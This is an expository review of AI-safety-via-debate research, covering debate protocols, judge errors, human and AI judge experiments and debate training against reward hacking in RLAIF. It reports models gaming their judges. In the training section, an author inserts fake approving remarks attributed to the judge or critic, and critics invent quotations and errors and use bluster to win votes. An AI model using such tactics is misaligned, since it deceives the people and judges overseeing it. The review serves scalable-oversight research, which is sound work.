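*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. The author breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the critic shows that ρ is above an agreed limit, the author loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

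In the drug example, the critic would pick one of the studies the author calls favourable. If the author is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of those studies don't support the drug, so the critic has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim. An author that relied on 50 studies out of 99 would lose immediately under a limit of 4, because a single error among the 50 would overturn its majority.

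In general, the critic catches a liar with probability at least 1/ρ per level, or 1/ρ^d over a debate with d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this lower bound is 1/64, so about 190 repetitions would be enough to catch the liar 95% of the time. The critic needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which subclaims are false. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one guarantees both that honesty is the best strategy for each agent whatever the other does and that the result holds for every question individually.

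They also proved that no method can manage with fundamentally fewer than ρ^d questions to the human judge on such an argument, if asking is the only way to learn what the judge thinks. For example, when a calculation is repeatedly split in half, both halves have to be right, so ρ is 2, and over ten levels ρ^d is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A critic that has no idea where the error is therefore needs about as many attempts as the calculation has steps.

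### Judges who keep making the same mistake

A debate ends with the judge ruling on a claim, and these proofs assume that this ruling is correct. In practice, a judge can make random or systematic errors. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the judge as giving each possible answer with some probability, so repeating the question enough times can show the judge's usual answer. For example, if each ruling is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five rulings is right 94% of the time.

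Repetition doesn't help if the judge always gets the same claims wrong. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of claims, and a liar can steer the debate towards any of a million final claims. About 10,000 of these would win the liar the debate, so the judge's 99% accuracy offers little protection. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Judges have weaknesses that a debater could use. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), for example, 62% of human judges sided with a debater who exploited a bias.

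Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, and Voudouris and colleagues argue that the jury should be diverse. If three judges are each wrong about 1% of claims and their errors are unrelated, the majority vote will be wrong about only 0.03%. The liar then has about 300 useful claims instead of 10,000, but still needs to find only one. If all three judges make the same errors, the number stays at 10,000. Voudouris and colleagues therefore want juries to withstand the worst claim a liar can reach, as well as the average one.

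Copies of one model make a poor jury because they tend to make the same errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five copies of a small model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. This is a weak test of voting because the single judge was wrong more than half the time, but the copies' errors were also clearly related. Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped panels of seven AI judges only when the panels were diverse. Those panels mixed both models and personas, so the benefit may not have come from using different models alone.

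### What the proofs assume

Trained models and real judges may not meet these conditions:

- The agents play their best strategies. In training, both might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, so that one of them can start lying again. When Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models in prover-estimator debate, the agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or stopped making informative arguments.
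- The critic has enough computing power. The 2018 theorem makes it unlimited, and prover-estimator debate requires somewhat more than the author has.
- An honest author can answer its own subclaims. A model may reach a correct answer without being able to break it down into claims that it can defend.
- Everyone agrees on whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the main claim. In science, researchers often disagree about exactly this.
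- The agents can predict how a person would rule on a single claim. They have to learn this from their training data or from earlier debates.
- The evidence is genuine. If an agent can invent a measurement or a quotation, the judge needs some other way to check it.
- The agents can't interfere with the scoring. If one of them could alter the software so that both always win, neither would have a reason to expose the other.
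- The judge rules correctly on the final claim, or at least makes errors that a liar can't predict.

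## Whether hearing a critic helps a weaker judge

The proofs about debate assume agents that argue well and a judge who rules correctly on the final claim. Experiments can drop these assumptions and measure how often a real judge reaches the right verdict after reading the arguments. Many use language models as debaters that are told to argue a side or check an answer but are not trained on the judge's verdicts. The researchers already know the right answers, so the results show whether criticism reduces a judge's errors, not whether it leads to new knowledge.

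### What debate has to beat

A judge's accuracy after a debate doesn't show whether the debate helped, because the judge may have known the answer beforehand. Researchers therefore compare it with the judge's accuracy alone or after *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer unopposed. They usually assign the adviser's answer at random, so it is right about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims such as whether home-made cloth masks protect less well than surgical masks. Each judge gave a first answer, questioned either two debaters (debate) or one adviser (consultancy) over three rounds, and answered again. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources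 to cite. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0% over another 448 sessions. Accuracy after debate was about 10 points higher than after consultancy and 7 points higher than in the judges' own first answers.

With consultancy, judges' average accuracy stayed near 60% because two large effects cancelled out. The session counts imply that judges went from 62% right to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth, and from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood, which it did about half the time. If the adviser had argued for the truth three times out of four and judges had trusted it just as much, they would have reached about 72%, slightly more than with debate.

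In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses its own answer. A strong model is often right, so a judge who trusts it can do fairly well, which makes open consultancy a harder baseline for debate to beat. Assigning the answer shows what happens when an adviser argues for something false, but open consultancy is closer to how people normally use a model.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

Most of the early experiments, from 2022 to 2024, used questions about a long story. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer them. Longer debates worked better when the debaters could quote a story that the judge couldn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate each other. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy, where a single expert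 argues for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and AI judges 76%, compared with 48%.

When the story is hidden from the judge, debaters can help by quoting the decisive passage. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed this advantage from some of their tests. According to Carro and colleagues, debate then did not consistently beat a judge answering alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

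### Code, logic and mathematics

Experiments with more recent models show more clearly what a critic adds when the judge can see the whole problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an author model wrote a solution and a critic model said whether it was correct. The critic could agree with the author. The two then exchanged rebuttals, and a weaker model judged the solution. The tasks were ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid, and programming problems with hidden tests. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics.

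They scored judges by *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising wrong ones:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision for correct solutions is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because it never rejects a wrong solution.

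In the table, "solution only" means the judge saw the solution with no defence or criticism. The consultancy is open. The last column gives the gain in ordinary accuracy from consultancy to debate, in percentage points.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
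| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 (may be zero) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 (may be zero) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 (may be zero) |

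The researchers published the accuracy figures after a reader objected that macro-F1 penalises consultancy for making judges agree more often. Debate still beat consultancy on accuracy in five of the eight cases. In mathematics, though, two of the three judges did at least as well when they saw only the solution. The author's one-sided defence had misled them, and adding the critic only brought the gpt-oss judge back to how well it did with the solution alone.

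In the three successful cases in code and logic, the judge mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions. The share of problems on which it accepted a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share on which it rejected a correct one hardly changed.

### What the critic has to know

In those three cases, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. After hearing the critic, the judge scored within three points of it. In the two code cases where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, so it had little to add. Every critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

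Elasky and colleagues also kept the debates between the large Qwen models but replaced the judge with a model as strong as the debaters. The consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 3 because the stronger judge could find most of the errors itself.

Debate's advantage also depended on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the author's defence and work through a test of its own. With simpler instructions, the smaller judge did better under consultancy, and debate's advantage halved to 7 points. With both the stronger judge and the simpler instructions, the measured advantage was 2 points, and the true advantage may be zero. Part of the original gain therefore came from instructions that made the judge do worse under consultancy.

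The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit. In the three successful cases, adding rebuttals left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, at least on code, where a second adviser defending its own solution made no clear difference with the larger Qwen pair and lowered the judge's score with the smaller one.

### What the judge has to do

A judge can gain from a critic only if it uses the objection well. In one programming problem, the program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The author's program treated every s ≥ n as possible. Without the critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that even the flattest tree gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and rejected the program.

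A gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed another objection. The author's program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1, and the critic named this input. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for 0, which it didn't have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution itself. On code, the gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16 to 31% with one. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, also checked less often with a critic. The judges that benefited from debate checked in at least 78% of cases with or without a critic. No person verified these classifications, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for small labelling errors to explain.

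The researchers conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of ability, which varies by subject. Below that level, it summarises the critic's argument instead of testing it. But even the better judges may rely heavily on the critic. The judge in the large Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap arises because critics tend to fail on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges adopting the critic's verdict.

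If so, the judge offers little protection against a misleading critic. These experiments didn't test that danger, because the critic wasn't trained to win and didn't have to disagree. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't adversarial debate. Their critics still made false objections, disputing a correct program in 3 to 11% of all coding cases but a correct grid in fewer than 2% of the puzzles. An invented bug can look plausible to a judge that doesn't run the code, whereas a false puzzle rule has to fit several examples.

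Measuring whether a critic helps a judge requires reliable ground truth. In an earlier trial on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong programs with debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this to faulty tasks and tests. Some of the programs labeled wrong had done exactly what the instructions asked. A review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, including a test that required three files to have the same name.

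### People and AI models as judges

In code and logic, the judge can in principle check everything. Carro and colleagues instead tested questions of fact that most people would struggle to answer, and compared human judges with AI ones. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had only supported research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

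Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three speeches of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Each of the 507 human participants took part in only one of five set-ups. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that no supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed.

| Judge | Help | Right before | Right after |
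|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Debate | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Debate | 68.2% | 58.6% |
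| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only four of these changes are statistically significant: the gains for people and GPT-5.2 after debate, the fall for Gemma, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 after consultancy. Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched to the true statement and 4 to the false one. Of the 80 people who had an adviser instead, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

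The human result needs some caution because the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and so had more errors to correct. Its final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but groups of this size could easily differ that much by chance. In the debate group, people with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, so most still chose the wrong statement.

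The AI models changed less reliably, but most were still much more accurate than the people at the end. They had probably learned many of these facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate. To create more room for correction, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. The researchers also told models to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, but some may have been following the instruction to hold the belief rather than weighing the evidence.

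Other models responded better. Averaged over true and false beliefs, GPT-4o improved from 54% to 61% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn much from them, while the small models were too weak to assess the arguments. They also note that judging debates may be unfamiliar to models trained to answer questions directly. These explanations are tentative, because the study didn't vary the ability gap independently of other factors.

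The small models had a more specific weakness, a bias toward whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Averaging over both orders removes this bias from the comparison, but the judge's individual verdicts still depend partly on the order of the arguments rather than their content.

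### Panels of several judges

Carro and colleagues formed 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate. The members didn't meet, and the researchers counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

The members' own accuracy rose by only about 13 points, so voting amplified the gain. A majority vote is more accurate than its individual members if each is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. For example, if three independent judges are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right 43% of the time. If debate raises each judge's accuracy to 58%, the majority is right 62% of the time.

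Discussion in small groups did not measurably improve participants' accuracy. They were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, although their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies showed strong pressure to conform. In panels of three, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Some of that fall came from panels that never agreed, which the researchers counted as wrong. Increasing a panel from three copies to seven didn't reliably help. Discussion helped the panels of seven that mixed models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%.

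Weighting votes by confidence is also risky with AI judges. Among people who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75. But AI judges assigned a false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence mostly reflected that belief.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

The most consistent finding is that a critic helps when it shows the judge something the judge doesn't know about, such as a passage from a hidden story, an unfamiliar fact or an error in a program. The benefit shrinks as the judge's knowledge or skill approaches the critic's.

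A judge that knows little about a subject can still benefit from a debate, as the human participants did, but it must be able to follow the arguments and test them. Small models often can't, which helps explain why they can do worse after a debate even though they have plenty to learn from it.

Results conflict most for AI judges. Rahman and colleagues found that all four types of AI judge did better with debate than with consultancy. The small Qwen2.5-7B reached 71% with debate, 19 points above its consultancy score. Carro and colleagues found that a version of the same model scored about 10 points lower after a debate, though the drop wasn't statistically significant.

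These results may conflict less than they seem, because the first compares debate with an adviser and the second compares it with the judge's own starting answer. A judge can lose accuracy in a debate and still do better than it would with an adviser who is wrong half the time. Rahman's debaters also had sources to cite, which may have given the judge more new information. Carro and colleagues tested consultancy with only one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, so their finding that debate is no better than consultancy may not apply to other models.

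The studies also found different effects from giving judges personas. In Rahman's study, AI judges given the background and beliefs of a human participant were 78.5% accurate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Carro's judges with assigned beliefs did much worse than those without. Carro's team wrote each false statement to follow from the false general belief, so a judge that stayed in character would usually choose it. A COVID-19 sceptic in Rahman's study could still be right about a particular claim.

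Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and judge on questions with known answers before relying on them. The test should show whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. Designers would have to assume that both results carry over from these easier questions to ones that nobody can yet answer.

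## Training author and critic on a judge's verdict

In those experiments, the verdict didn't affect any reward, so critics gained nothing from a false objection. When both players are trained on the judge's verdict, the critic can be rewarded for inventing errors and the author for writing solutions that merely look right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the two together in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used mathematics problems with known answers so they could compare the judge's verdicts with the truth throughout, but they never used those answers in training.

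In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's judgement supplies the reward for training another. Developers can use it where no program can check the result, such as a summary of a long document. The risk is judge hacking, in which the model in training learns to exploit the judge's errors.

### One round of the game

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both author and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stay frozen. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them on its own. The author initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

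A round goes as follows:

1. The author reasons in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the author's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The author's reward is the share of the eight votes it wins, and the critic receives the rest.

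If six of the eight votes go to the author, the author receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Their rewards always add up to 1, so the players have the same incentives as in a zero-sum game. Averaging eight votes also makes the reward less dependent on chance than a single verdict.

During training, the software picks one turn at random, generates the preceding turns once, and then generates several versions of the chosen turn. It continues each version to a verdict and makes the versions that earn higher rewards more likely. About half of each batch therefore trains the author and half trains the critic.

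In a longer version of the game, the author answers the critique with a rebuttal. The judge reads the solution, critique and rebuttal, and the rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution. Critiques and rebuttals are limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a player that exceeds the limit loses reward in proportion to the excess.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the author. In the *single-player* version, the same judge rewards the author with no critic involved. In the other, a program rewards the author whenever its final answer matches the known correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

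In a post about the experiment, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the critic serves only to make the training reward more accurate, because a deployed system would leave it out. They would even let the critic lie, as long as the author ends up giving correct answers.

### A measure of the judge

A rising reward can mean that the author is solving more problems or that it is fooling the judge more often. To tell these apart, the researchers measured how closely the verdicts followed the truth, using the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

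MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose an author writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct, and then learns to present them more persuasively without solving any more problems. The verdicts might change like this:

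| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted, out of 70 | 63 | 68 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 30 | 9 | 24 |
| Author's average reward | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The judge's accuracy falls by only 10 points, but the MCC falls by more than half. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

### Higher accuracy that lasts

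In the single-player version, the author's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell, and the MCC fell steadily. With debate, accuracy levelled off at its peak, and the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 percentage points over the judge alone, and known answers gained 4.7, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. This percentage is uncertain because the figure for known answers comes from a single training run. If the true peak for known answers were at the lower end of its interval, 75.85%, debate would have recovered about 66%. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the single-player peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because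 the estimate treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The lasting accuracy matters more in practice than the two points, because the researchers could find each peak only by knowing the answers. A developer who doesn't have the answers can't tell when to stop training, and training the single-player author for too long makes it worse.

Some of debate's steadiness may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained the author's solutions. Either change could delay judge hacking even if the critic contributed nothing, and the paper reports no single-player run at the lower rate. It is less clear that slower training would explain debate's higher peak.

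Two attempts to help the judge without adding a critic did worse than the plain single-player version. The author learned to hack the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions. Requiring the author to write in short numbered steps made its accuracy peak lower and fall more sharply.

When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the author rewarded for matching known answers did well on those problems but less well on new ones. Rewards from the judge carried over to new problems more fully. This difference helps explain why judge hacking is so easy to learn, since a phrase that fools the judge can work on almost any problem, while the method that solves one problem may be useless for the next.

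### What the players learned

When trained without a critic, the author learned to insert remarks into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or the critic, agreeing that the solution was correct. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

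In one problem, a boss adds nine letters, one at a time, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters might be typed, given that letter 8 is done by lunch. The author answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, since the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may bring it later in the afternoon. The judge accepted the author's solution, which included the remarks "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win". Bob was the name of the critic, who wasn't taking part.

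With a critic, the author stopped impersonating the others, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned two main tactics. It pointed out steps that the author had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also nitpicked, for example by complaining that the problem didn't say whether its numbers were real or complex, but this won only a few votes and rarely a majority.

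In one sample debate, the author had to find the smallest possible value of a product, but calculated it for a case that can't occur. The critic explained in a few sentences that an equation that must have three positive solutions has only one real solution in that case. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and rejected the answer. In another debate, the author solved a problem correctly, but the critic accused it of mishandling the case in which the first term is zero. The judge saw that the author had checked that case, so it dismissed the objection.

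The usual prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely toward the end. In another run, the prompt told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the author, and it ended up behaving the same way. Training rewarded the critic for every vote against the author, whether or not the vote was deserved, and this overrode the instruction to be fair.

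### Limiting what the critic can write

The word limit was essential. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor longer texts. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the author's accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense, because an author that loses whether its answer is right or wrong has almost no reward to learn from.

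The critic also has the advantage of moving second. It can adapt its attack to the solution, while the author has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think some imbalance is useful because it forces the author to be very convincing. They were less happy that the critic used its advantage by writing in bold and capitals and telling the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

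With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, although the author's accuracy stayed stable. A tighter limit leaves less room for bluster, but also for explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless something restricts the players, and they consider word limits a crude solution. They also allowed draws in preliminary runs, but the results were no better than without a critic.

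A critic that can recognize correct solutions may still fail to convince the judge. The researchers froze an author and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. When rewarded for reaching the right verdict itself, the critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well. It improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

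### A weaker judge and instructions to mislead

To test how much the results depend on the judge, the researchers weakened it by switching off its reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. It could then rarely solve a problem by itself. The MCC fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the author could also write a rebuttal. Accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge without one. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, which was already stable.

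The arguments got worse. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied on inventing quotations from the author's solution and falsely claiming that the author had misread the problem. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. When the author was allowed a rebuttal, it responded with capital letters and accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal, possibly because the author could expose an invented quotation by pointing to its original text.

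The researchers also told the players to mislead the judge, instructing the author to hide a subtle mistake and give a wrong final answer. At first the author obeyed, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After enough training, the author ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, both with and without a critic, apparently because a correct solution was easier to defend than a convincing false one.

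With the weakened judge, the critic too received misleading instructions. It kept inventing errors until the end and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the author's accuracy rose about as much as with an ordinary critic. This is a mild test, because prompted behavior is easy to unlearn. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not stop so easily.

### Checking for cycles

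A stable win rate could hide cycling, so Kenton and colleagues tested for it with *cross-play*, in which saved versions of the author face critics from the same point in training and from slightly earlier and later. They saved versions every 5% of the training run.

The author improved against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved against a given author until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently. If they had been cycling, each new version would have kept beating the opponent's previous version, but the researchers saw no clear sign of this. Both seem to have stalled instead, which fits with accuracy levelling off at around the same time. The researchers could still have missed a very slow cycle, because neighbouring versions would differ only slightly.

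### An author that improves while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained an author and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The author's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with harsh, unfounded objections, so the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version where the critic also had the last word, it learned to call the solution correct at first and then call it wrong in its closing statement, when the author could no longer reply.

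The author can still improve under such a judge, because it only needs correct solutions to receive more reward than wrong ones on average. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution is four times as likely to be rewarded. An author can therefore learn from a judge whose individual verdicts are unreliable, as long as the critic doesn't win every time.

Wells and colleagues used easier problems than Kenton and colleagues did, most of which their model could solve before training, and they limited each response to 768 *tokens* (words or parts of words). Kenton and colleagues suspect that this limit was a way to weaken a model that had little left to learn. In their own experiment, the author model still had many problems to master, and the critic still had to learn how to find errors. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors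 to point out, so inventing some may be its best chance of winning. The 50- to 150-word limit on critiques in the DeepMind experiment probably matters too. Wells and colleagues describe their results as preliminary because they ran each version only once.

### Whether the critic has to be trained

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study these games. It generated many texts and selected the ones that did best with the judge, instead of changing a model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. Weaker models acted as judges.

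In *best-of-n* selection, the player draws n texts at random from its pool and keeps the one the judge likes most. A larger n stands for more training. If a text ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance that the player ends up with it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The best of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The critic selects in the same way but looks for the lowest score. The group first worked out how well each solution would survive the selected critiques, then had the author select among its solutions on that basis. This let the group strengthen one player without changing the other.

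The experiment covered 28 questions of three types: programming problems, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed this, and it also reduced judge hacking on the proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. On the proofs, letting the author reason at greater length helped more than debate did.

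Strengthening the critic made almost no difference. An author selected against the critic's ordinary objections was about as accurate as one selected against its most damaging ones. In a follow-up analysis, using several critiques of each solution helped a lot, mainly because averaging over them gave a more reliable score. Picking out the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

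One of the group's examples shows how a stronger critic can win for partly wrong reasons. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. Its formula matched the one example in the problem. In a typical critique, the critic tried several small cases and found no error, which left the judge leaning slightly towards the program. In the most damaging critique, the critic tried a network with one point in the middle and one on each side. It said that the correct value was 4 while the formula gave 6, and the judge rejected the program. The formula is wrong for this network, but the correct value is 5, because the first step reaches one side and getting from there to the other side takes 4 more steps on average. The judge reached the right verdict without noticing the critic's mistake.

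In preliminary runs at DeepMind, by contrast, critics with frozen weights did no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the author. The results may differ because selection can only choose among texts the model already writes, whereas over a long training run an author can learn tricks that work against one unchanging critic, much as the Core War programs evolved to beat a single fixed opponent. Selection also can't show a trick spreading from one question to another, the way the impersonations did. Arcadia Alignment's samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic, and the group suggests one might appear on harder questions or with more pressure on the author.

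An older experiment also found that direct refutation mattered less than expected. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to argue for an assigned answer about a story that the judge couldn't read. The model learned to prefer speeches that left the judge more confident in the model's assigned answer. This training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, whereas training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not. A 2023 Anthropic project also trained models to debate by self-play, but according to Arnesen and colleagues it didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

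Arnesen and colleagues then separated the effect of hearing both sides from that of refutation:

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68% |
| Two opposing advisers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing advisers, side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could answer the other | 77% |

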